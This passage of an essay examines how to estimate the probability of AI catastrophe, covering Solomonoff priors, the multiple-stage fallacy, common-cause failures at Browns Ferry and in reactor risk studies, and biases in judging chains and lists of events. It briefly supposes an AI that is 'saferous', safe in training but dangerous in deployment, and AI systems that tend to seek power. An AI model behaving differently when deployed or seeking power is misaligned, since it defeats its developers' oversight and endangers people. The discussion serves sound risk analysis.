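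However, a large number of sequences does not make an outcome probable. More than 10¹³⁹ sequences contain at least 900 heads, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yet the probability of at least 900 heads is only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶², because vastly more sequences contain fewer than 900. Similarly, someone who thinks of a thousand stories about how AI could destroy humanity has not shown that the outcome is likely, because the total probability of those stories can still be very small if each one is very improbable.

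The coin also provides an outcome that is both very complex and fairly probable. If we list half of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, chosen at random, even the shortest description of a typical list takes nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits, which is more than any physical computer could store. But the probability that the next 1,000 tosses produce a sequence on the list is exactly one half.

### When simplicity does limit the probability

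Simplicity does limit the probability that the Solomonoff prior assigns to a single, fully specified history. Let K be the length of the shortest program that prints the history and then stops. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states Levin's coding theorem, which puts the history's probability between c₁ × 2^(−K) and c₂ × 2^(−K), where the constants depend only on the choice of computer. A typical record of 1,000 coin tosses has no description much shorter than the record itself, so its probability is at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, up to a constant factor. A record of 1,000 heads has a much shorter description, so its probability is much higher.

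No forecast comes close to this level of detail. *AI 2027* is long and specific for a forecast, but it leaves out nearly everything that will happen in the years it covers, so an enormous number of complete histories are consistent with it. Marcus could therefore argue that the scenario is improbable by citing the conditional probabilities of its steps, but not by citing its length.

Simplicity can also limit the probability of a broad outcome, on a demanding condition. Choose a small number ε, and let S be the set of hypotheses that give E a probability above ε. Since no probability is greater than 1, the hypotheses in S contribute at most their total weight, w(S), to the sum. Every other hypothesis gives E a probability of ε or less, and the weights of all the hypotheses add up to 1, so the others contribute at most ε between them. Therefore

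P(E) ≤ w(S) + ε.

For example, suppose a sceptic shows that the hypotheses under which AI has more than a 1% chance of causing human extinction have a combined weight of 2%. The probability of extinction through AI is then at most 3%. This would be a valid argument from simplicity to a low probability, however many routes to extinction anyone could describe.

The sceptic has to show that every hypothesis with much weight makes extinction unlikely. Showing that one alarming hypothesis is complex removes only one term from the sum. Complex hypotheses can also have a large combined weight, as in Huemer's example of the 1,000 complex theories.

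The sceptic also has to consider simple hypotheses, such as "Companies sometimes release powerful systems that they do not fully understand", and show that extinction is improbable if they are true. That takes knowledge of AI systems and of the people who build them, which the length of a hypothesis does not provide.

By the inequality above with ε set at 0.1, anyone who thinks a catastrophe more likely than not must likewise think that the hypotheses giving it more than a 10% chance have a combined weight of over 40%. A 10-bit hypothesis that makes catastrophe certain adds only about 0.1% to the probability of catastrophe. One elegant theory of why AI must end in disaster is therefore not enough unless the theory itself is highly probable.

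### How the choice of language changes the penalty

All of these weights depend on the language in which one writes the hypotheses. English is a poor choice, as Yudkowsky shows with the explanation "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." The sentence is short because the listener already knows what a witch is supposed to be. People also once explained lightning as the work of an angry and powerful being. A program that simulated a mind capable of anger would be far longer than one that simulated Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, even though the angry being sounds simpler. A critic who counts the clauses in a forecast about AI is therefore not measuring its description length. "Engineers will sort it out" has five words, but a program would need a great deal of information to represent engineers and what they can do.

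Programming languages avoid the hidden complexity of English words, but there are infinitely many of them. The invariance theorem limits how much they can disagree. Any universal computer U can run programs written for another universal computer V if it first receives an interpreter, a program that translates V's instructions into its own. If the interpreter takes c bits, the shortest description of anything on U is at most c bits longer than the shortest description on V. The same reasoning applies in the other direction. Taking c as the length of the longer of the two interpreters gives

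|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x,

where K_U(x) and K_V(x) are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of x on the two computers. The constant c depends on the computers and not on x. For a description millions of bits long, a difference of 100 bits hardly matters.

The choice of computer can greatly change the weights of particular hypotheses, because c is an exponent. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that changing the computer can multiply a hypothesis's weight by up to 4ᶜ. One factor of 2ᶜ comes from the change in the hypothesis's length, and the other from the change in the total used to normalize the weights. Hutter describes 100 as a reasonable size for such constants and says that even 2³⁰ might be reasonable. With c = 100, the factor could be up to 4¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

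Two languages can also rank the same pair of hypotheses in opposite orders. Suppose that on computer U the first hypothesis takes 20 bits and the second takes 30, so the first has 1,024 times the weight of the second. If the lengths are reversed on computer V, the second has 1,024 times the weight of the first. Each description has changed by only 10 bits, which the theorem easily allows.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives an example with a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" computer, which has different basic operations, the second program is shorter, so the Solomonoff prior for that computer favours a one as the next digit. The name comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue". In Neth's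 version, an emerald is grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about the next one.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, apply this puzzle to AI safety. They define "saferous" as safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise, and suppose that the condition holds throughout training but fails in deployment. A developer who trains a system on safe responses has then also trained it on saferous ones. Most people would call "safe" the simpler description, but in a language with "saferous" as a basic word, "safe" would need an extra condition. Anyone who appeals to the simplicity of the safe hypothesis therefore has to say why their language is the right one for measuring simplicity,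 although the example does not make dangerous behaviour likely.

Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that the invariance theorem, which defenders of the prior sometimes cite, makes the choice of computer unimportant in only one sense. For any two fixed computers, the difference in complexity per digit shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. But if the sequence is fixed before the computers are chosen, the difference can be "literally anything", and so can the ratio between the two probabilities.

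In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) take opposite sides on Algorithmic Idealism, a theory that uses the Solomonoff prior to give the chances of what a person will experience next. The theory handles the problem strictly: a statistical claim counts as part of it only if the claim holds for every choice of universal computer. By this standard, nobody could use the prior to say that a catastrophe has a probability of one in 26 billion, or of one half. The two inequalities for P(E) would meet the standard, since they hold on every computer, but the weights in them differ between computers.

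### What the Solomonoff prior can justify

Hutter defends the prior mainly by its long-run success. Suppose a computable process produces the observations and the shortest program for it has K bits. The squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities then add up, on average, to at most K × ln 2, however long the sequence continues. If K is 100, the limit is about 69. Because the total is limited, the predictions must eventually come very close to the true probabilities.

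This guarantee holds whichever computable process generates the data, but it is of little use for a single forecast. A total error of 69 allows dozens of completely wrong predictions at the start of a sequence, and human extinction can happen only once. Hutter says that predictions for short sequences can be arbitrary. He recommends including all scientific knowledge in the data, which turns a short sequence into a long one and makes the choice of computer matter less.

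Sterkenburg doubts that the long-run guarantee supports Occam's razor at all. The proof depends on the prior giving some positive weight to every hypothesis in a very large class, not on it giving simple hypotheses more weight. Sterkenburg also points out that one can define exactly the same family of priors without mentioning program length, for instance as weighted averages over all the hypotheses, so simplicity is one way to describe these priors rather than the reason they succeed. His objection seems sound, and it counts against citing Solomonoff's work as proof that the world is probably simple.

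A further, practical obstacle is that no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given result. Defenders answer that people can approximate it, for example by limiting how long each program may run. Critics also object that the prior depends on the choice of computer, and defenders answer that any two versions will almost certainly come to agree as the data accumulate.

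Neth argues that a defender cannot rely on both answers. His argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which starts with any prior that a computer can calculate and builds a sequence by working out at each step which digit the prior favours and writing down the other one. A computer can produce this sequence, yet the prior never gives the next digit a probability above one half and so gives the infinite sequence a probability of zero. Every computable approximation to the Solomonoff prior gives some computable sequence a probability of zero in this way, and the sequence can differ between two approximations. The theorem that guarantees agreement no longer applies to them, and more data may even increase their disagreement. People can therefore have a prior they can use or a guarantee that their choice of prior will stop mattering, but not both.

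Ebtekar and colleagues offer the most recent defence, and they accept much of this criticism. They grant that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, and that a Solomonoff prior can distribute its probability arbitrarily over the sequences of any given length. They favour hypotheses that are easy to reach from what they call an information vantage point, meaning all the information a person already has, rather than hypotheses that are simple in an absolute sense. For example, a description of *Hamlet* has to include the whole text for someone with no such information, but the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for someone who knows where to find a copy.

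Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, a rival method can predict a sequence better than theirs only to the extent that it already contains extra information about that sequence. The result applies to one standard way of scoring predictions over a whole sequence. It compares methods of prediction and does not show that the world is simple; they say that we cannot be sure the world has any structure. A critic who adopted their approach could still give a complex hypothesis about AI a low prior, but would have to measure its complexity against everything already known about AI systems and the people who build them.

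## Giving each step its probability when the earlier steps have happened

Nobody can measure the description length of a hypothesis about AI, so a critic who wants the probability of a catastrophe usually goes back to the chain rule and estimates each step by judgement. The chain rule is exact, but each probability after the first has to be conditional on the earlier steps. To estimate the fourth step, the critic has to suppose that the first three have happened, work out what kind of world would have allowed them, and judge the fourth step in that world. An estimate that skips this can be too high, or too low by a factor of ten or more.

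### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver published "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom" on his site FiveThirtyEight. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination: the early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's overall chances at 2%.

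Trump won the nomination. By early January 2016, Silver had raised his estimate to 12 or 13%, according to Morris (2016). At least four stages still lay ahead, and a 50% chance of passing each would have given Trump no more than about a 6% chance of the nomination, so Silver had already moved away from his original numbers. In March, when Trump had passed four stages, prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, while Silver's original numbers for the last two stages implied 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

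A single surprise is weak evidence against a forecast of 2%. If someone correctly assigns a probability of 2% to each of fifty independent events, there is still a 64% chance that at least one of them happens. The comparison in March is more useful because it concerns the conditional probabilities of particular stages, though betting markets can be wrong too.

*We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver's own review of the episode, in which he wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate, rather than putting the result down to bad luck. Small changes to the stage probabilities are enough to produce a figure in that range. If each stage is given 70% instead of 50%, the product is about 12%.

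It is less clear that the list of stages caused the mistake. Silver explained in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* that he had not used a statistical model for his early forecasts. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, the election forecaster Wang (2016) agreed and added that the data had long pointed to Trump. Someone who neglected those data could have reached 2% without listing any stages.

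### The three errors

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, criticised Silver's forecast in March 2016, before Trump had secured the nomination. He granted that a low prior might have been reasonable. His objection was to the way Silver had reached it, and he described three errors that people usually make in estimates of this kind:

1. They multiply unconditional probabilities. By the time the delegates matter, Trump has survived months of scrutiny and outlasted most of his rivals, and a candidate who can do that probably has strong support. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead imagined the later stages with the weak candidate he believed in when he wrote the article.
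2. They treat a step as necessary when the outcome could come about without it. Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much in Silver's case. Missing routes are a large subject of their own.
3. They give middling probabilities to everything, so a long enough list of steps makes any outcome look improbable. A sceptic who wants a low answer will also be tempted to make the list longer.

Yudkowsky added that knowing about the first error is not enough to avoid it. People who imagine a surprising event change their minds much less than people who see it happen. A forecaster in 2015 could write "supposing Trump has won the early contests" and still think of him as a candidate who loses.

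### Is the method at fault?

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his numbers had been conditional all along. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business was conditional on society not having collapsed. He had also thought it fairly unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world that had reached that step would probably have very cheap computers.

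Kaufman saw only one serious route to revival, scanning the brain and running it on a computer, and he put the probability of physical revival below 0.1%. He had not wanted a low answer, and had decided in advance to sign up if the product came out above a set threshold. But he accepted that such estimates deserve less trust because it is very hard to imagine several surprises in a row and fully take them in. He also admitted that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he corrected in a later version.

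A comment under Yudkowsky's post explains why the conditional numbers were still hard to get right. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the reason might be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. An estimator with about thirty steps would have to look for such explanations at every step.

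Kaufman defends the method in general by pointing to businesses, which often estimate how many people will complete a process by multiplying the shares who get through each stage. He says this works much better than guessing the total. The comparison is fair, but a business can measure its conditional probabilities. A shop, for example, can count how many of the people who fill a basket go on to pay. Forecasters of AI don't have such counts, so they have to imagine that the earlier steps have happened.

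Other defenders joke about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The rule is a theorem, so a critic can't refute an estimate just by pointing out that it has several stages, and has to identify a wrong number or a step the outcome does not need. Several people objected to the word "fallacy" for this reason under Yudkowsky's post. One comment there also quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters multiplied stages all the time.

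It is unclear how often the method gives answers that are too low. Yudkowsky chose Silver's forecast and Kaufman's estimate because he thought they were bad, and nobody yet knows whether cryonics works. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, claims that the answers are systematically low, though it notes that good evidence from actual forecasts is lacking. Its main argument is that people underestimate how strongly the steps are connected. It compares the forecaster to a trader who bets against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on successive days and loses each time. The trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing the next day, even if the reasons for the four bets had nothing in common. Similarly, a forecaster who supposes that three unlikely steps have happened should give more credit to whoever expected them.

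### A common cause behind five steps

A small calculation shows how much these connections can matter. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, and a forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 that AI systems have a general tendency to seek power. If they do, each step has a probability of 0.9. If they don't, each step has a probability of 0.2. In either case, the steps are independent of one another.

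Each step taken alone has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. If the forecaster multiplies this number by itself five times, the result is 0.41⁵, or about 1.2%. The correct calculation treats the two kinds of world separately:

0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.2⁵ = 0.1771 + 0.0002 = 0.1774, or about 17.7%.

The first answer is too low by a factor of 15. The tendency to seek power is a common cause, a single fact that makes all five steps likelier together. The chain rule gives the correct answer too, if each step has its conditional probability:

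| Step | Probability of the tendency, given the earlier steps | Probability of this step, given the earlier steps | Probability of all steps so far | The same, multiplying 0.41 each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 66% | 66% | 27.1% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 90% | 83% | 22.4% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 88% | 19.8% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 90% | 17.7% | 1.2% |

In the second row, the probability of the tendency rises from 0.3 to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66, once the first step has happened. The second step then has a probability of 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.2, also about 0.66. After three steps the tendency is almost certain, and the later steps lower the product only slightly.

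A forecaster who knows the rule but moves each step's probability only halfway from 0.41 to its correct conditional value gets a joint probability of 5.7%, about a third of the right answer.

A common cause can also make catastrophe less likely. Suppose instead that the five events are failures of five safeguards, and that any one failure causes catastrophe. If the failures were independent and each had a probability of 0.41, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.59⁵, or about 93%. With the common cause it is only 77%, because the failures tend to happen together, so there is a better chance that none happens. People who list many things that could go wrong and treat them as independent therefore overestimate the danger.

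### Reluctance to give extreme numbers

Even someone who conditions correctly may be reluctant to assign the high probabilities that a long chain needs. Yudkowsky calculated that for Trump to have a 74% chance with two stages left, he needed something like 90% for winning enough delegates and 80% for the convention after that. He thought these figures would have sounded overconfident without the market, especially to readers who had learned that events people call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time. But a person who applies that lesson by keeping each step near 50% ends up extremely confident that the whole chain won't happen.

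The writer Zack Davis gives an example with more steps. Suppose a claim has a true probability of 0.9, and someone divides it into 24 parts that must all be true. If they give each part a probability of 0.95 and treat the parts as independent, they get 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29, for the whole claim. To get 0.9, they would have to give each part about 0.996. Few people would give a probability that high to anything uncertain, and hardly anyone can tell by introspection whether they believe something at 0.95 or 0.996.

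Davis uses the example against an argument for expecting catastrophe, rather than safety. In his dialogue, a pessimist says that some two dozen things will change when AI systems become more capable than people, and that developers will not handle all of them correctly on the first try. The other speaker asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. By similar reasoning, nobody could have built a program that makes pictures people enjoy, because it would have to get hands, birds, composition and colour right. Such programs exist because learning to do one of these things well goes with learning to do the others.

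A reader objected that developers did not get pictures right on the first try either. Early image generators made terrible pictures, and engineers improved them over many attempts in which failure did no harm. This is a good objection because, unlike the list of two dozen changes alone, it gives a reason to think that the chance of success on a first attempt is low.

The 0.29 reached by splitting a claim into parts can also be correct. If 24 safeguards are independent and each works 95% of the time, all 24 work at once only 29% of the time. Correcting for a reluctance to assign high probabilities requires finding out how the parts are connected, not simply replacing every 0.95 with 0.996.

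The same reluctance can inflate a small probability. Suppose three steps each have a true conditional probability of 1 in 1,000, but a cautious forecaster will not go below 5% for anything. The product should be 1 in a billion, but the forecaster gets 1 in 8,000. Kaufman describes a related mistake. Someone who gives 50% to going to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China has contradicted themselves unless they expect any war to be against both at once. Middling numbers can make an outcome look too unlikely when it requires every step on a list, or too likely when any one of several alternatives would be enough.

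### Common causes in nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because reactors have several copies of important safety equipment and a meltdown usually requires many failures. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) traces the first attempt to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster to a 1953 memo by a statistician at General Electric, which ran weapons reactors in Washington State. He proposed studying each event in the chain leading to a disaster and combining the results. Eight months later, the company recognised that it could not get realistic figures, partly because its staff had difficulty imagining all the ways a reactor could fail.

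In the 1960s, a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a catastrophic accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. According to Bartel, the Commission understood that the estimate was so far off because common-cause accidents are hard to estimate. His example is two pumps that both fail because someone maintained them incorrectly.

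The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full study of reactor risk, the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), in October 1975. It included an appendix on common cause failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, count the study as the first guideline on how to model them. By then, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already shown how much damage one cause could do.

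On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant used a lit candle to look for air leaks and set fire to a plastic foam seal around some cables, according to NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975*. Thousands of cables burned for about seven and a half hours. The fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems and many of a second reactor's, and NRC (2013) credits the operators' improvisation with preventing damage to the reactors. The plant had backups for its safety systems, but Lochbaum (2016) notes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that the fire damaged the cables of both the systems and their backups.

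Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues reviewed WASH-1400 in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) and found its treatment of common causes inadequate. They illustrated the problem using three events that each have a probability of 1 in 100. Multiplying these probabilities gives one in a million for all three events, which is correct if the events are independent but can be wrong if they share a common cause.

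One of their examples comes from the fire itself. Eleven relief valves kept the pressure in the reactor low enough for operators to add water. Seven failed early and the last four after about five and a half hours. Those four shared a supply of compressed air, which ran out because the operators had used the valves so often. WASH-1400 treated the time of the last failures as random and calculated a 63% chance that they could have come sooner. Lewis and colleagues compare this calculation to seeing a car go 250 miles on a full tank and concluding that it has about one chance in seven of going 500 miles on the next.

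The simplest way to allow for common causes is the beta-factor method. It divides the probability Q that a component fails into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

The first part covers failures that affect one component alone. The second covers failures with a shared cause, which the method assumes will disable every component of that kind. Suppose three pumps each fail on 1 in 100 occasions, and one tenth of these failures have a shared cause, so β = 0.1. The probability that all three fail is then about

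(0.9 × 0.01)³ + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0000007 + 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. Without the common cause it would be one in a million. Adding more pumps hardly helps, since ten of them would still all fail about once in 1,000 occasions. A much smaller β also matters. If only 1 in 100 of the failures had a shared cause, the ten pumps would all fail about once in 10,000 occasions, while treating them as independent would give 10⁻²⁰.

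Most American risk studies now use more detailed versions. The NRC's current handbook uses the alpha-factor model, which is based on how often past failures involved one component, two, three and so on. Suppose that of 100 failure events in groups of three pumps, 95 involved one pump, 4 involved two and 1 involved all three. If each pump fails on 1 in 100 occasions, the model gives a probability of about 1 in 9,400 that all three fail. Nearly all of that probability comes from events that disable the whole group at once.

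The handbook also tells analysts to raise the probability of a common-cause failure once one component has failed, and warns that leaving it unchanged always underestimates the risk. This is the same rise in conditional probability as in the five-step example. But some models overestimated the risk, perhaps significantly in some cases, by assuming that components in different reactors were as closely connected as those within one reactor. The NRC has records of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021, and in a preliminary review only about 10% involved similar components in different reactors at the same site. The handbook now tells analysts to multiply the relevant factors by 0.1.

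Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such records to estimate a β from. They can still ask what single fact would make several steps happen together, and try a few values for that fact's probability.

### When an early step makes later ones less likely

An early step can also make a later one less likely by making people more cautious. Let A be the claim that an AI system causes a serious but limited accident, and B the claim that developers later release a far more capable system without adequate controls. Suppose P(A) = 0.5. If the accident happens, governments and companies take precautions, and P(B|A) is 0.2. If it doesn't, P(B|not A) is 0.6. The unconditional probability of B is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% for the accident and the release together, which is twice the correct figure of 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.

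The Browns Ferry fire led to such precautions. The NRC issued recommendations in February 1976, guidelines in 1976 and 1977, and binding rules in 1980. The rules required plants to separate the cables of a safety system from those of its backup, or to insulate them heavily. Anyone who estimated in 1974 how likely a fire was to disable a reactor's safety systems, and then used the same figure for the years after a major fire, would have left out this response.

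The response was also incomplete. About two decades after the new rules, NRC inspectors found that many American reactors still lacked these measures, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #98*. A warning should lower the conditional probability, but only as much as people's actual behaviour justifies.

People can also intervene while an accident is under way. Lewis and colleagues thought that WASH-1400 overstated the risk by leaving out trained operators' ability to adapt, as operators did at Browns Ferry. Its inadequate treatment of common causes had the opposite effect, so they could not say whether its overall probability of a meltdown was too high or too low. They were certain only that the study had understated its uncertainty.

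An early event can raise the probability of a later step in one way and lower it in another. A company that finds dangerous faults only when they cause trouble, and fixes each one, improves its systems. But its record also suggests that it will not find the next fault in advance, which is bad news if that fault would be fatal. There is more reason for hope if a company has found its previous faults before they did any harm. The order of events alone does not show which effect is stronger, so an estimator has to judge that in each case.

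### Signs that a chain has been badly filled in

A reader can often spot a bad chain without knowing the right numbers:

- Every step has the same probability, as with Silver's 50% or the 5% that Marcus gave each of his eight conditions. Real conditional probabilities usually change along the chain, as they do in the table above.
- The product changes when the steps are taken in a different order. For the commuter, a late bus followed by a missed train has a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Starting from the missed train gives 0.18 × 0.78, which is also 0.14. An estimator who gets two different answers has made a mistake in at least one of them.
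- The estimator cannot say what would explain the first few steps if they happened. Without an explanation, there is nothing to show how they bear on the next one.
- Nobody in the chain reacts to anything. If a disaster in the third step leaves the behaviour of governments and companies in the fourth exactly as it was, the estimator has probably used an unconditional number.
- The same method makes the opposite outcome improbable too. Ten steps to catastrophe at 80% each give 11%, and so do ten steps to a safe future. If one of the two must happen, their probabilities have to add up to 100%, so at least one of the lists has numbers that are too low or steps that the outcome does not need.
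- The estimator would not stand by the remaining numbers if the early steps came true. Silver's last two stages implied a 25% chance for a Trump who had passed the first four, and anyone filling in such a chain can ask beforehand whether they would bet at those odds.

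## Counting the other routes to the same outcome

Even if every conditional probability in a chain estimate is correct, the estimate gives the probability of only one route to the outcome. There may be other routes, just as the commuter could miss her meeting even when her bus was on time.

The product is a lower bound on the probability of the outcome if the steps together are enough to bring it about, and an upper bound if the outcome cannot happen without every one of them. The product equals the outcome's probability only when both conditions hold.

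Most published chains meet the first condition better than the second. Winfield's list includes a step in which the AI improves itself into a superintelligence, but an AI could cause the same disaster without improving itself if its developers had made it that capable. The product of his steps' probabilities is therefore a lower bound on the probability of the disaster. A critic can repair such a list by broadening the step to "an AI becomes far more capable than people, by whatever means", but would then need to estimate a new, higher probability for it.

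### Bounds for several routes

Suppose an outcome can come about by routes R₁, R₂ and so on up to Rₙ, and in no other way. Then

largest P(Rᵢ) ≤ P(outcome) ≤ P(R₁) + P(R₂) + … + P(Rₙ).

The left side is the rule for disjunctions. The right side holds because adding the probabilities counts every case of the outcome at least once, and more than once if two or more routes happen together.

The gap between the two bounds can be wide. Take ten routes with a probability of 2% each:

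| How the routes are related | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| They wholly overlap, so that all ten happen or none does | 2% |
| They are independent | 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3% |
| They exclude each other | 10 × 2% = 20% |

If the routes share a common cause, the probability of the outcome falls between the figures in the first two rows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments give up all oversight of AI, and that the routes are possible only if this happens. Each route then has a 20% probability, independently of the others. Each route still has a probability of 2% overall, but the outcome has a probability of 0.1 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 8.9%.

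A sceptic can use the upper bound without knowing how the routes are related. If the only ten routes to an outcome have probabilities that add up to 0.1%, the outcome has a probability of at most 0.1%.

The upper bound stops being informative when the probabilities are large. If two independent routes to extinction each have a probability of 60%, the bound is 120%, but the probability of extinction is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. Humanity can go extinct only once, so one can also estimate the probability that each route causes extinction first. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to 84%, but each is lower than 60%. If the two routes are equally fast, each has a 42% probability of causing extinction first.

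### The same risk year after year

When a risk recurs every year, each year is a separate route to the same outcome. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The same arithmetic applies to projects. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report in *Facts vs. Fears* that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir first fills. A country that builds 200 has about a 49% chance of losing at least one, if the failures are independent. Now suppose an AI project causes a catastrophe only if four steps happen, with conditional probabilities of 40%, 30%, 60% and 70%. The product, 5%, is the probability of catastrophe from one project. Across ten such projects, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 40% if they were independent. AI projects share methods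 and learn from each other's mistakes, so the real figure could be well below that.

Uncertainty about the yearly rate lowers the probability over a century. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, which averages 1%. Over a century the first rate gives a probability of 9.5% and the second 85.3%, so the overall probability is about 47%, compared with 63% for a rate known to be 1%. If there is instead one chance in ten that the rate is 10% and nine in ten that it is zero, the average is still 1%, but the probability over a century is only 10%.

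The years are no longer independent in these examples, because each safe year is evidence that the rate is low. Multiplying 0.99 by itself a hundred times leaves out this evidence. After 50 safe years in the first example, the chance that the higher rate is the true one falls from 50% to 29%, and the risk for the next year falls from 1% to about 0.6%.

### How people judge chains and lists

People make predictable errors when they estimate, without calculating, the probability that several events will all happen or that at least one of them will. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between bets. The first was on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red. The second was on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red. The third was on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that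 was 10% red. The probabilities of winning are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.52. Most people preferred the second bet to the first and the first to the third, so in both comparisons they chose the bet they were less likely to win.

Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates for compound events stay too close to the probability of a single component. People overestimate the chance of succeeding on all seven draws when each has a 90% chance, and underestimate the chance of succeeding at least once in seven tries at 10%. For catastrophes, the direction of the error depends on how someone presents the case. A catastrophe described as a chain of events will seem too probable. One described as a list of separate ways things could go wrong will seem too improbable, as will one that follows if any one of several safeguards fails.

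This result is compatible with the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people underestimate the probability of a chain of events, because the two errors have different causes. Bar-Hillel's participants could see the proportion of red marbles in each bag, and the draws were independent, but they failed to multiply. Silver did multiply, but he assigned probabilities to the later stages that were too low. A forecaster can overestimate the probability of a story on first hearing it, then underestimate it after writing down the steps.

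### Lists with missing branches

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice that a list is incomplete. A fault tree is a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail. Theirs showed why a car might not start, with six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. One group of college students saw the whole tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed. The researchers told everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

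Anyone fully sensitive to the missing branches would have moved their share to "all other problems". The results, with a later group of professional mechanics, were:

| Who saw a shortened tree | "Other", full tree | "Other", shortened tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students (no starting system, ignition or mischief) | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students (no battery, fuel system or engine) | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
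| 16 mechanics (no starting system, ignition or mischief) | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and his co-authors describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, as almost as insensitive as the students. The mechanics did somewhat better than that description suggests. They transferred about 41% of the missing share to "other", while the students who saw the same shortened tree transferred about 16%. But the mechanics still failed to allow for more than half of what was missing.

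The experiment shows that the groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not whose were accurate, because it compared the groups with each other and not with repair records. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged a starting failure from any cause less likely than people who saw the full tree did. A forecaster who works from a short list of routes to catastrophe will therefore tend to underestimate the total probability, even after adding an entry for all other routes.

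Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider three explanations: the missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure whether a cause belongs under "other" or under a named branch, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. This trust is reasonable when the list comes from an expert who has searched thoroughly, but much less reasonable when it comes from a critic who needed only one story to criticise.

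Detail can also raise an estimate. Fischhoff and his co-authors found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches, though adding detail within the branches had only small effects. A report that treats "AI-assisted cyberattack" as one danger and divides "loss of control" into six may make loss of control look larger just because it was divided.

### Unpacking

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from an accident" and "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event, but people usually give the longer description a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler call listing the possibilities in this way unpacking.

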